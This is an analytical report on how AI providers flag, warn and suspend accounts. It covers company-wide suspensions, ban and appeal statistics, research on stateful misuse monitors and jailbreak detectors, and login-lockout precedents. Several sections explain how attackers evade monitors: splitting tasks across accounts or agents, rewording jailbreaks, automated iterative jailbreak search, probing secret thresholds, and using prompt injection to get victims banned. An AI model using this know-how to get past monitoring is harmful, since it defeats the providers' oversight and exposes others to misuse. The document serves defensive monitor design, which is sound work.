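| Google Cloud | Staff review and a request for clarification | The AI platform or other cloud services | Answering Google's questions |
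| Amazon Bedrock | Email asking how the customer uses the service | One model or all of Bedrock | AWS support |

Anthropic bases its warnings to API customers on thresholds for the whole account, so all of a company's end users count toward one total. If the threshold is a fixed count, it has the bias against heavy users described earlier.

Google may restrict the Google account of someone who repeatedly violates the rules for one of its AI products. That account may also hold the person's email and photographs, so a wrongful restriction could do much more damage than losing access to a chat assistant.

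Amazon may suspend a customer for not answering its email. The message goes to the address on the AWS account, so a company that set up its account years ago and no longer reads that mailbox could lose access even if it did nothing wrong.

The customer's contract can also affect how a provider investigates a flag. For most of its own models, Google may log a customer's prompts and let employees read them after a classifier detects suspicious activity. By default, it exempts customers with a negotiated master agreement from this logging. For certain advanced models from other developers, including Claude Fable and GPT Astra, Google normally logs all prompts and responses for up to 30 days, which gives investigators more context.

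### When a whole company loses access

On 17 April 2026, an executive at the Argentine financial technology company Belo complained publicly that Anthropic had cut off more than 60 employee accounts. NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning* quotes Anthropic's notice, which cited "a high volume of signals" of policy violations without specifying which policy or whose activity was involved. Employees lost their conversation histories and the connections between Claude and their other software. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reports that Belo regained access after 15 hours and that the only apparent explanation was a false positive.

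OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026) attributes the wrongful suspension to automated safeguards. But Anthropic wrote in its notice that staff had reviewed the signals before it revoked access. If so, human review did not prevent the error. Nobody has published what the signals were, so they may not have been filter blocks.

In *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, alpinisme, an employee of an agricultural technology company, described a similar suspension of about 70 users. The post says that nobody was warned, not even the administrators, and that the company had heard nothing a day and a half after appealing. Staff wondered whether conversations about fertiliser or satellites had caused the suspension. The company's separate API account kept working, and Anthropic billed the company for it, but the administrators could no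 longer see how anyone was using it because Anthropic had banned their email addresses. Anyone misusing Claude at the company could have continued through the API while the people best placed to find them were locked out. The post gives only the employee's account and does not name the company.

Suspending an organisation for one person's activity greatly increases the number of innocent people affected. Suppose each employee has a 0.1% chance per month of being flagged by mistake, independently of the others. If one flag is enough to suspend a company of 60 people, each mistake cuts off all 60 instead of one. The company has about a 6% chance of losing access this way in any month and about a 51% chance over a year.

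A provider may still have good reasons to suspend an organisation. Attackers can set up a company account and add members, so closing one login would achieve little. The provider may also be unable to tell who made a request when a product sends it without an identifier. The second reason seems weaker for Belo and the agricultural company, whose employees had their own Claude accounts. In such cases, the provider could suspend the employee's account first and ask the company's administrators to investigate.

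Anthropic's help page now says that when Anthropic pauses an organisation over unusual activity, members whose own accounts are in good standing can see which organisation is on hold and request a review. This at least lets employees tell whether the problem is with them or with their employer, which the agricultural company's staff could not do at first.

### Bans, appeals and reversals

Anthropic publishes half-yearly totals of the accounts it bans. The first two rows below come from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), and the last two from the January and July 2026 editions of *System Trust and Reporting*. The percentages are calculated from the rounded totals.

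| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals | Overturned, as a share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

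Anthropic overturned 0.37% of its bans in early 2026. This equals the share of bans that were wrong only if every wrongly banned user appealed and Anthropic decided every appeal correctly. There was only about one appeal for every 29 bans. If the remaining bans were wrong as often as appealed bans were overturned, about 1.2 million of the 11.4 million would have been mistakes, almost 30 times the number Anthropic overturned.

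The true number is probably well below 1.2 million, because someone who opens hundreds of fake accounts has less reason to appeal than an honest customer. But some honest customers don't appeal either, especially if they used a free account and can easily switch to another service. Reviewers can also reject a valid appeal, or restore a real offender's account to give them another chance. Some appeals may concern bans from an earlier period.

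Anthropic's totals combine several kinds of ban. The company closes accounts for repeated policy violations, for being created in unsupported countries, and for breaking its terms of service. An appeal can succeed because Anthropic was wrong about a user's location, which does not show that a safety filter made a mistake. The totals therefore do not show how many bans followed repeated blocks, or how many of those bans were mistaken.

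Between the last two periods, bans rose almost eightfold and reversals about 25-fold. This could be because detection became less accurate, reviewers became more generous, or the mix of accounts Anthropic banned changed. Anthropic also changed its published description of the bans. In August 2025 it mentioned only violations of its usage policy, but since January 2026 it has also listed its terms of service and its rules on supported regions.

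A provider could measure wrongful bans better by having reviewers who do not know the original decision examine a random sample of bans, including those nobody appealed. The result would still depend on the reviewers' accuracy. To estimate the risk that an innocent customer is banned, the provider would also need to divide the number of wrongful bans by the number of innocent accounts on the service.

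### Secret thresholds and the case for giving reasons

Providers have a good reason not to publish their thresholds. Elastic's alert rule is public, so an attacker who knows a company uses it can avoid triggering it by waiting an hour after each block, and still make more than 20 blocked attempts a day. OpenAI says only that its enforcement thresholds for Codex vary by product and will change over time.

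Keeping the threshold secret offers limited protection, because an attacker can learn roughly where it is by sending prohibited requests from a spare account until a warning arrives. This works less well if opening an account requires identity checks or payment. The provider could also vary the threshold slightly between accounts, but two customers with the same record might then be treated differently.

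Warnings also help attackers, who learn when to move to another account and have time for more attempts. If an attacker sends 100 harmful requests a day and the filter stops 90% of them, 70 would get through during a seven-day warning period. The same week may give an innocent company enough time to find one misbehaving user and avoid losing access. Whether the warning is worthwhile depends on how much harm those 70 answers could do. Microsoft may skip the chance to explain in severe cases, and OpenAI offers a warning and time to correct the problem only for some violations.

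A provider can keep the exact threshold secret and still tell the customer the kind of violation, the dates and the requests involved. OpenAI's alerts about running agents include a category of concern and the identifiers of the affected request and response, so that developers can find the work in their own records. With similar details, the agricultural company could have checked whether fertiliser was the problem. An attacker already knows which requests were visibly blocked, so listing those would reveal little. Listing requests the provider flagged silently would reveal more, because the attacker could work out which wording goes unnoticed.

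Explaining a suspension also helps when the account holder is the victim. In *Paid Tier 3 Gemini API User Suspended for “Hijacked Resources”*, a developer describes a suspension email from Google that mentioned abusive activity, hijacked resources and a possibly compromised project. The developer could not tell whether the cause was a security breach or an unusual technical setup. If a thief had been using the account, more detail would have helped the owner find and revoke the stolen key.

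OpenAI asks people who appeal a warning or closure to explain why they think it was a mistake, which is difficult if they do not know which conversation caused it. OpenAI says its closure notices include the reason, but Belo's notice from Anthropic cited only the usage policy as a whole. The EU Digital Services Act sets out factors for suspending users, but these may not apply to a ban over chat requests. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some aspects of Claude.ai and states that others are outside the law's scope.

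Services also differ in what happens when a user loses an appeal. Anthropic lets banned users delete their accounts and export their data, though it may restrict the export depending on the violation. According to *Account Suspensions for Usage Violations*, the video-generation company Runway cancels the user's plan without a refund if it rejects their appeal, and the user loses access to their work. Letting an honest user retrieve their files would reduce the harm of a mistaken ban without restoring access to the model.

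Reviewing appeals carefully requires staff, but a manageable number. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in six months, or about 2,200 a day. At ten minutes each, they would occupy about 46 people working eight hours a day, seven days a week. Reviewing all 11.4 million bans this carefully before they took effect would require about 1,300 people. A provider that could not afford that many reviewers might still review established business accounts before suspending them, since there are far fewer of them and a single mistake can stop dozens of people from working.

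## Experiments with monitors that remember earlier requests

Providers use an account's history when they count strikes or tighten checks after a run of risky requests, but they publish little about how well this works. Researchers have built their own stateful monitors and reported the error rates. Most of these monitors store each request with a score for how suspicious it looked, not just a count of blocks, so they can also use requests that no filter blocked.

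Each experiment counts whatever its monitor evaluates, which may be one user's history, a group of similar requests from several accounts, or a single agent session. In this section, "agent" means the running program.

### One user's most suspicious requests

Distributed misuse can happen within a single account. Fraudulent job applicants, for instance, have asked for a cover letter in one request and interview answers in another. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested whether a monitor could recognise such users in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. They started with 50 biology questions that safety-trained models refused and had a small model break each one into pieces. For comparison, they also broke up questions that leading models almost never refuse.

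GPT-5 answered about 1% of the original questions and 48% of the pieces they were split into, so it still refused about half the pieces. These refusals came from the model rather than a filter, but a provider could have logged and counted them.

The researchers measured detection by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful item above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Llama Guard scored 0.60 when judging each piece by itself. Training it on examples of the same attack raised its score to 0.76.

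A monitor with memory can consider several requests together, as long as it still remembers them. The simplest design gives a classifier the user's most recent requests, and the researchers assumed it had room for about 30. This worked well when half of a user's requests were harmful. But if only 1 request in 100 is harmful, the last 30 will include no harmful requests about 74% of the time.

Their alternative stores the 30 requests that a filter scored as most harmful, however old they are. When a new request arrives, a model reads the stored ones, starting with the most suspicious, and labels the user harmful or benign. If a user has sent 400 requests and four were harmful, all four stay in the store unless more than 26 harmless requests outscore one of them. Once the model labels a user harmful, the service refuses all of that user's later requests, so wrongly labeling a user harmful has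 much the same effect as wrongly suspending them.

When Llama 3 70B read the store, AUC rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for users. The chance of ranking a harmful case below a harmless one fell by about half, from 29% to 14%. The fine-tuned Llama Guard, which is much smaller, improved only from 0.76 to 0.79. A larger model is probably better at working out what 30 separate questions have in common.

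An AUC of 0.86 is still too low to justify account sanctions. If the scores of hostile and innocent users follow two bell curves of equal width, a monitor that falsely flags 0.1% of innocent users would catch about 1% of hostile users at an AUC of 0.71 and about 6% at 0.86. Among a million accounts with 100 hostile ones, the better monitor would flag about six hostile users and 1,000 innocent ones.

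The researchers also reported precision as harmful requests became rarer. These figures are for monitors set to catch 90% of harmful cases:

| Share of harmful requests | Precision, judging single requests | Precision, judging users from the store |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 400 | 0.4% | 18.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 13.9% |
| 1 in 4,000 | Below 0.1% | 17.4% |

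Judging single requests became almost useless as harmful ones grew rare. The store's precision did not decline in this way, but at least four in five of its flags were wrong in every row. (The paper labels this share "FPR", although it is not the false-positive rate.) The last row is also hard to accept as evidence of detection. If the histories were no longer than the 400 requests in the main test, most of the supposedly harmful users in that row would have sent no harmful requests. The flat precision there may mostly reflect how many hostile users the test included. Precision would be far lower on a real service, where hostile users are much rarer.

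### Jailbreaks that change over time

A filter can also learn from earlier attacks during training, without keeping a record of each user. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) studied jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to make a model answer something it would normally refuse. The researchers collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. Each jailbreak could be reused with many different harmful requests. Most came from a website where users posted jailbreaks and voted on them, and the researchers used the votes to simulate how each one spread.

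A filter trained on the first month's data initially missed 0.2% of jailbreaks, and nine months later it missed 5.5%. If a user sent 20 jailbreaks and each got past the filter independently at these rates, the probability of at least one getting through would rise from about 4% to about 68%, while the expected number of blocks would fall only from about 20 to 19. A provider watching the block count would hardly notice that its filter had become much easier to get past.

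Piet and colleagues then retrained the filter every week on its own verdicts. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this cut the share of missed jailbreaks from about 4% to 0.3%, which was as good as retraining with human labels. Self-training worked because new jailbreaks resembled old ones closely enough for the filter to label most of them correctly. It also required enough human-labelled data at the start. When people had labelled only the first week's data, the self-trained filter missed 2.7% of jailbreaks even at a false-positive rate of 0.3%, compared with 0.2% for a filter retrained on human labels.

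For attacks unlike anything in the training data, Piet and colleagues built a second detector that probes a suspected jailbreak to find out what it does:

1. A moderation tool checks the model's answers, and only prompts that produced a harmful answer go further.
2. A language model separates the suspected jailbreak from the harmful request it carried.
3. The detector combines the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests, each for a different type of harm, and sends them to a small test model.
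4. If the answers contain at least five types of harm, the detector classifies the prompt as a reusable jailbreak.

This detector caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The retrained filter did better on the same data. But on two kinds of automatically generated attack that the data did not include, probing caught 51% and 79% of the successful attempts, while the retrained filter caught 10% and 14%.

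A confirmed reusable jailbreak should be stronger evidence against an account than an ordinary block. A historian's question about bombs might trigger a filter, but it is unlikely to make a model answer several unrelated harmful requests. However, some of the detector's false alarms began with innocent prompts containing words such as "wound" or "abuse", and the researchers recommend the detector mainly for alerting analysts to possible new attacks.

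Both detectors judge single prompts, so a provider would still need a rule for adding up the flags on each account. About 17% of the prompts in the collection were jailbreaks. If only 1 prompt in 10,000 were a jailbreak, about 9% of the prompts the retrained filter flagged would be jailbreaks, even with its very low error rates. The researchers assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or adjust to it.

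### Grouping requests from different accounts

A separate store for each user cannot reveal a task split across several accounts. In May 2026, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, some of whom had also worked on the per-user store, published a monitor for this problem in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. They first built a test attack in which one model divided a hacking exercise among several agents, none of which had the full task. A standard monitor, which judges each agent's conversation separately, caught this attack only about a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds of attack.

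Their own monitor handles each new request in five steps:

1. **Score.** A standard monitor rates the request, together with the conversation so far, from 0 to 1 for suspiciousness.
2. **Embed.** Another model converts the conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers.
3. **Group.** The system compares the embedding with the average embedding of each existing group. The request joins the closest group, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
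4. **Add up the highest scores.** Each group keeps its suspicious conversations and discards duplicates. The system adds together a fixed number of the highest scores.
5. **Escalate.** If the total crosses a threshold and enough of the individual scores are high, a language model reads the new request alongside the group's most suspicious conversations. It then allows or refuses the request.

A request also goes to this last model if its own score is high but not high enough for an immediate refusal. Few requests reach this model, and comparing each request with group averages is much faster than comparing it with every earlier conversation. For about 99% of requests, the delay is therefore close to the standard monitor's.

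To test the monitor, the researchers mixed the conversations from 50 attack tasks into harmless records of coding agents and web use. They counted a campaign (all the conversations for one attack task) as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests. The false-positive rate was the share of harmless conversations in which the monitor refused something.

| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Campaigns caught | False-positive rate |
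|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Grouping | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Grouping | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Grouping | 85.0% | 4.30% |

At a false-positive rate of 1.47%, grouping raised the share of campaigns caught by about 11 percentage points, or five or six out of 50. The improvement is useful but modest, and it could easily be larger or smaller on other tasks. At 85% recall, grouping roughly halved the number of harmless conversations that the monitor interrupted.

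The monitor still raises many false alarms. Brown and colleagues give an example with 272 attack conversations and 27,200 harmless ones. At a false-positive rate of 1.47%, the monitor would interrupt about 400 of the harmless conversations. If the attack conversations came from 50 campaigns, it would catch about 33 of them, interrupting about 12 harmless conversations for each campaign caught. If only 1 in 10,000 conversations were attacks, that number would rise to about 1,200, even if recall stayed the same. Recall would probably fall, because the researchers found that the advantage of grouping narrows as harmless traffic grows.

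The test also treated all the hacking exercises as prohibited, although students and security testers use such exercises legitimately. The researchers say they are not arguing that models should refuse them.

### Traces of repeated attempts

Six people then spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of the monitor. They had full access to its workings and produced more than 100,000 attacks across 2,985 sessions and 1,159 user IDs. The researchers had designed the monitor for tasks divided among accounts and were surprised that it also caught ordinary jailbreaks. People who were refused tended to try variants of the same prompt in new sessions, often under new user IDs, and the variants ended up in the same groups.

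The monitor's flag rate for harmful requests kept rising as related activity built up in other sessions. Within one conversation, the rate rose early on and then levelled off, even as the conversation grew much longer.

A block limit is meant to measure this persistence, but an attacker who opens a new account starts again at zero blocks. In the first section's example of sixty accounts, a monitor that grouped requests by content would have had 90 blocks to assess together.

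The exercise also showed that an earlier version raised false alarms because ambiguous requests stayed in a group's memory too long and kept adding to its total. In response, the researchers removed duplicates and passed only the most suspicious entries to the final model. Removing duplicates also keeps identical retries from inflating a group's total, and it would do the same for a count of blocks.

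Grouping was even more effective against programs that automate the search for a jailbreak. These programs send many variations of a prompt and use each block to choose the next one. In *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) built a version of the grouping monitor and tested it on 35 harmful requests. One standard attack program got 77% of the requests past a stateless filter but 0% past the grouping monitor. Another program's success rate fell from 80% to 9%. However, the tests included no harmless traffic, so the attacks may have been easier to find than they would be on a busy service.

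The grouping monitor also blocked 3.5% of harmless requests on real chat prompts, ten times the stateless filter's 0.35%. In this version, once a group contains five requests, a second model judges whether the group is harmful. If so, the monitor blocks every later request that joins the group, including those from honest users who ask about something similar.

Including blocks of this kind in an account's count would badly distort it. An innocent user who sent 500 requests could expect about 2 blocks from the stateless filter and about 18 from the grouping monitor. The limit calculated earlier for 500 requests flags accounts at seven blocks, so it would flag nearly every such user. A provider that uses both systems should record group blocks separately, because they may reflect other people's requests more than the user's own.

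### Whether the flags come in time

Brown and colleagues counted a campaign as caught even if the monitor refused only its last harmful request, so they also measured how many harmful steps the attacker took before detection, counting missed campaigns at their full length. With 100 harmless conversations for each attack conversation, grouping reduced this figure from 37.2 steps to 25.4. Depending on what the steps were, an attacker could still do a lot of damage in 25 of them.

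The October 2026 benchmark by Pramod and colleagues tests timing more directly. It contains about 6,200 conversations between users, agents and tools. For each harmful conversation, the researchers marked a "harm window", which opens when the agent first commits to a harmful action and closes when it carries out the overall goal. In one example, an agent drafts an email to steal passwords at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. The window runs from message 25 to 68. A flag at message 1 would interrupt the agent before it had done anything wrong, while the attacker would already have the data by message 71.

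The table shows results for harmful tasks that the user had split into ordinary-looking requests. The model Gemma 4 was the monitor in every row, and the researchers allowed it to flag at most 10% of harmless conversations.

| What the monitor reads and judges | Harmful tasks flagged | First flag inside the window |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message, judging the action | 78% | 33% |
| The whole conversation, judging the requests together | 96% | 17% |
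| The whole conversation, judging the agent's latest action | 94% | 43% |
| Passages that a separate step selects from the conversation | 93% | 50% |

Memory increased the share of harmful tasks that the monitor flagged, but whether it improved the timing of the flags depended on what the monitor judged. When the monitor judged the user's requests together, its first flag came within the window at most one time in six. When it read the same conversation but judged the agent's latest action, its first flag came within the window 43% of the time. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the best thresholds after seeing the results. With thresholds set on separate data, the share of first flags within the window fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

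Nearly all the mistimed flags came too early. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 of them and found that most concerned preparatory steps that caused no direct harm. In one case, nothing harmful had happened. Some flags were only about one message early. For example, the monitor flagged a user's request just before the agent agreed to it. Counting flags up to four messages before the window as timely raised the in-window share by 14 to 27 percentage points.

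Early flags are more useful for deciding what to watch than for deciding when to stop a session. Pausing an agent at message 1 may interrupt legitimate work. The provider can instead add the flag to the user's suspicion score without interrupting the agent, and by message 25 the score may be high enough to justify a closer check.

Pramod and colleagues copied the harmful conversations and changed each copy so that the agent refused at the point where it had first done something harmful. Most of the monitors that judged actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies. The researchers count these flags as false positives because the agent did nothing harmful. But when a provider is deciding what to do about an account, a refused request can still be evidence of what the user wanted. A provider that added up these flags would need to record whether the agent had acted, so that reviewers did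 not mistake an attempt for a completed attack.

Monitors that focus on requests also do poorly when the user is the victim. On the benchmark's prompt injections, the monitor that judged requests together had an AUC of 0.52, little better than guessing, while the one that judged the agent's actions reached 0.985. In the tests on split-up tasks, one model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated the tools, so results may differ with real agents. The large gap still suggests that a history of user requests is the wrong record for detecting a hijacked agent.

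### Which requests belong together

Whether memory helps depends on whether the provider can tell which requests serve the same purpose. Sabolić and colleagues found that attackers who adapt to monitors that group requests can defeat them. Sun and colleagues proved that, unless the provider can reliably link accounts, using request history cannot give both strong protection and few false blocks.

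The difficulty is deciding which requests to count together. Keeping a separate memory for each account may split one attacker's requests among several records, while sharing memory across the service may combine requests from unrelated people. Sun and colleagues tested a monitor that had exact information about which kind of help each request would provide and added this up across all users. It stopped every attack in the test but blocked about 22% of the harmless requests for the same kinds of help.

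A group of similar requests is weak evidence against any one account, because the requests may come from students with the same homework. In that case, refusing one request would deny one student an answer, but suspending every account in the group would lock out the whole class.

Better evidence would have to come from outside the requests. Sun and colleagues suggest reliable identity links, payment records, reputation and privacy-preserving credentials, which could let users prove something about themselves without revealing who they are. A provider can also make new accounts more expensive or limit what an unverified account can do with powerful tools. According to the 2025 paper on the per-user store, changing accounts already takes an attacker effort and may itself look unusual.

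Some honest users may be unable to pass the checks because they lack a bank card or official identity document, and others may not want to link their private conversations to their legal name. A provider could reserve strong identity checks for its most dangerous capabilities and leave ordinary use open. It could then link accounts to people more reliably where misuse could do the most harm, and rely on weaker signals elsewhere.

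### Summed scores and block counts

Counting blocks treats a request that scored just below the blocking threshold the same as a request for a recipe, because neither is blocked. Adding up suspicion scores preserves the difference between them. In the invented cases below, a filter blocks any request that scores 0.9 or more. A plain rule sends an account for review after five blocks. A grouping rule adds the five highest scores in a group of similar requests and sends the group for review if the total is 3 or more.

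| Case | Five highest scores in one group | Sum | Most blocks on one account | Which rule triggers a review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One harmful task split among five accounts | 0.7, 0.7, 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 | 3.1 | 0 | Grouping |
| One jailbreak reworded on five accounts | 0.95, 0.95, 0.9, 0.85, 0.8 | 4.45 | 1 | Grouping |
| One innocent account with false alarms on five unrelated topics | 0.95, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.35 | 5 | Plain count |
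| A class with the same security homework | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.65, 0.65 | 3.4 | 0 | Grouping |

The filter blocked nothing in the split task, so counting blocks could not detect it. The jailbreak case produced three blocks, but on three different accounts. Grouping by topic helped the innocent account, because its five false alarms fell into five groups and were never added together. The remaining weakness is that the homework class had a higher total than the real split task.

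Another advantage of adding only the highest scores is that an attacker can't lower the total by sending many harmless requests. Those requests would lower a block rate and the running score in the sequential test described earlier.

The same property creates a bias against heavy users. Suppose 1% of an innocent user's requests score above 0.6, and five such scores trigger a review. The chance of accumulating five is about 0.3% for someone who sends 100 requests and about 97% for someone who sends 1,000. Large groups of similar requests have the same problem. A provider could correct for this by letting old scores expire or by raising the threshold as the number of requests grows, much as the funnel limits did for block counts.

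Adding up scores also requires the scores to be reliable. Hu found that some models assign very high confidence to their false alarms, and a few such scores could push an innocent group over the threshold. A filter update can also change the sum without changing the number of blocks. If harmless programming questions used to score 0.3 and now score 0.65, none would be blocked, but any five similar ones would total more than 3.

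None of the experiments compared summed scores with a plain count of blocks on the same traffic. Brown and colleagues compared their whole system with a monitor that judged each conversation separately, and some of the improvement probably came from the language model that read the grouped conversations at the end. Their results support using summed scores to choose what to read more closely, but don't show that a high total alone could justify suspending an account.

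A provider could make the missing comparison with its own logs. It could apply both rules to the same month of traffic, set each threshold to produce the same number of cases, and have reviewers judge the cases without knowing which rule selected them. The better rule for investigations would be the one that found more misuse for the same amount of review.

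## Login lockouts and rate limits as a precedent

Researchers have studied for more than twenty years how many wrong passwords a website should allow before locking an account. Login limits apply to accounts, so this section compares them with sanctions on an AI account, not with pausing a running agent.

### How a login system counts failures

A simple lockout rule has three settings: how many failures to allow, over what period to count them, and how long the lockout lasts. By default, Ping Identity's *PingOne Recognize*, a login product, allows five failures in ten minutes and then locks the user out for ten minutes. Any successful login resets the count to zero.

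RSA's *Password Lockout Examples* describes a user whose company allows four failures. The fourth wrong password, at minute 3, locks the user's password login for 30 minutes. If the user enters the correct password at minute 25, the system ignores it, and the user has to wait until minute 33.

The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from NIST, the US standards institute, require a system to disable a password or other login method after at most 100 consecutive failures on one account. The owner must then link a login method to the account again. Agencies may set a lower limit, and the system should reset the count after a successful login. NIST chose 100 to balance the chance of a correct guess against the trouble of recovering an account. With a six-digit code, 100 guesses have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of success.

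OWASP's *2.2.1 Anti-automation controls are effective at attacks*, an entry in a checklist for web developers, sets an hourly limit instead, allowing up to 100 failed logins an hour on one account. With that limit alone, an attacker could make 876,000 guesses in a year. NIST's rule would stop the same attacker after 100, unless the owner's successful logins kept resetting the count.

### Three tries, five or ten

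The best-known limit on failed logins is three. In *Ten Strikes and You're Out*, Brostoff and Sasse (2003) analysed ten weeks of logs from 386 users who were not subject to the usual limit on login attempts, and found that 10% of attempts failed. They predicted that allowing ten attempts instead of three could reduce password reminder requests by up to 44%.

If attempts failed independently, a 10% failure rate would produce three failures in a row only once in 1,000 tries. The predicted saving suggests that failures cluster, as false blocks do, and that many people who fail three times would soon remember their password.

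Accounts of Brostoff and Sasse's study differ on how allowing ten tries would affect security. Herley and Schechter (2019), in *Distinguishing Attacks from Legitimate Authentication Traffic at Scale*, report that the change would have had a negligible effect on missed attacks. Renaud, English and colleagues (2014), in *You have Three Tries Before Lockout*, state that Brostoff and Sasse did not investigate the effect on security.

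Renaud and colleagues therefore simulated an organisation whose employees forget, share and steal passwords. They ran 500 simulations for each limit of 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 and 13 tries. Raising the limit from three tries to five prevented about six lockouts per simulation on average, and higher limits brought no significant further reduction. Logins with somebody else's password also became slightly rarer, which the researchers attribute to fewer employees being locked out and then borrowing or stealing a colleague's password. This result depends on how they modelled employees, and they say it still needs to be confirmed in a real organisation. If the same happens with AI services, a suspended user could switch to a colleague's account, and their requests would then appear on the colleague's record.

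Login records also suggest a limit of three is too strict. Javed and Paxson, in *Detecting Stealthy, Distributed SSH Brute-Forcing* (2013), studied eight years of logins at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Legitimate users occasionally failed several times before succeeding, but rarely more than ten. The few who reached 20 failures all appeared to have set up a program with the wrong password. Javed and Paxson counted users as legitimate only if they eventually logged in, so the figures leave out people who gave up.

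A login limit can be generous because a guesser normally needs a huge number of attempts. In a 2007 abstract that Schneier reproduces in *Strong Web Passwords*, Florêncio, Herley and Coskun argue that with a three-strikes rule, a password of about 20 bits makes guessing against one account unrealistic. Twenty bits is about a million equally likely possibilities, so allowing ten tries instead of three raises the guesser's chance from about 3 in a million to 10 in a million.

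### Guesses spread over many accounts

Many people choose predictable passwords, and according to Herley and Schechter, about 100 common ones cover roughly 5% of accounts. An attacker can therefore try one common password on each of many accounts, which is the login equivalent of distributed misuse. Herley and Schechter estimate the best success rate at about 0.1% per guess. At that rate, one guess on each of 10 million accounts would open about 10,000 of them, and no account would have more than one failed login.

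Attackers also try passwords stolen from other websites, which may work the first time. *The 23andMe Data Breach* (2025) cites an experiment in which Fail2Ban, a rate-limiting program, reduced login attempts on decoy servers by 99.2%. But that figure doesn't measure break-ins, and the paper warns that rate limits cannot entirely stop attackers who have leaked passwords.

Login systems can also count failed logins from each internet address across all accounts. Herley and Schechter advise counting only distinct wrong passwords, because a badly configured program may keep resending the same one. Attackers can get around this count by using millions of hijacked computers, some of which share addresses with honest users.

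Javed and Paxson instead counted failures across the whole laboratory. They grouped password logins into batches of 100, of which about seven normally failed. For each batch, their detector added the number of failures minus 12 to a running total, which could not fall below zero. It raised an alarm when the total exceeded 20. An attack that raised failures to 17 per batch would add five to the total each time and trigger the alarm on the fifth batch, after about a day.

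The alarm did not show who was responsible, so a second step looked for computers that had tried the same servers or usernames. It excluded any that had previously logged in under the username they were trying. The method flagged 99 attack periods, nine of them wrongly, and identified 9,306 attacking computers, two of which had broken in. A limit on each computer's failed logins would have missed all of these attacks.

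Javed and Paxson found that they had misclassified only 37 harmless computers. The true number may be higher, because they assumed that any computer that never logged in successfully was hostile. The control charts described earlier are also limited, since an AI provider can use them to decide when to investigate but not which accounts to suspend.

### Locking out somebody else

Anyone who knows a username can lock the owner out by entering wrong passwords on purpose. With the settings in RSA's example, four failures every half hour, or 192 a day, would keep the account locked indefinitely. Raising the limit to 100 makes this attack more work, but a program can still easily send 100 wrong passwords.

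Attackers could get an AI account suspended in the same way. Visitors to a company's public chat assistant could send forbidden requests until the provider suspended the company's account. Someone could also use prompt injection to make other people's agents attempt actions that a filter blocks. A provider that traces blocks to end users and checks what an agent had read is less likely to punish the victim.

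NIST suggests three ways to make it less likely that an attacker will lock a user out. The system can require a test that is hard for bots, make the user wait longer after each failed attempt, or check whether the login's location, browser and timing are normal for that user.

### A delay that doubles

Suppose a login system imposes a one-second wait after the first failed attempt and doubles the wait after each further failure. The table shows the total wait before a given attempt, with and without a one-hour cap on each individual wait.

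| Attempt | Total wait without a cap | Total wait with a one-hour cap |
|---|---|---|
| 4th | 7 seconds | 7 seconds |
| 11th | 17 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 21st | 12 days | 9 hours |
| 101st | Longer than the age of the universe | 3.7 days |
| 1,001st | Longer still | 41 days |

An honest user who mistypes a password three times waits a total of seven seconds. Without the cap, an owner who had forgotten the password could be shut out for days. Even with it, a guesser needs 41 days to make 1,000 wrong guesses, which would give only a 0.1% chance of finding a random six-digit PIN.

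Resetting the delay after a success helps the guesser a little. If the owner logs in once a day, the guesser can make about 35 attempts between logins, compared with 24 a day at the cap. The failure count also never reaches NIST's limit of 100. Over a year, the guesser would have about a 1.3% chance of finding the PIN.

The delay does little against someone who spreads guesses across accounts, because they can try others while they wait. It can also make hostile lockouts easier. Once the delay reaches an hour, 24 well-timed wrong passwords a day could keep the owner out almost continuously, compared with 192 under the fixed lockout. To avoid this, the system needs to treat logins from the owner's usual device differently from a stranger's.

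### Scoring logins by risk

Freeman, Jain and colleagues (2016) developed a way to do this in *Who Are You?*, using login data from LinkedIn. Their system scores logins that have the correct password, because an attacker may have stolen it. For each feature, such as the IP address or browser, it divides how common the value is among all logins by how common it is in the user's history. It then multiplies these ratios by estimates of how suspicious each value is and how likely attackers are to target the user.

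Suppose 80% of a user's logins come from her home network, which accounts for 0.2% of all logins. Dividing 0.2% by 80% gives a ratio of 0.0025, so the network makes an attack look much less likely. Now suppose a login comes from a network that accounts for 0.1% of all logins, and the system estimates a 0.01% chance that she would use it. The ratio is then 10. The system never sets that chance to zero, because honest people travel and change providers.

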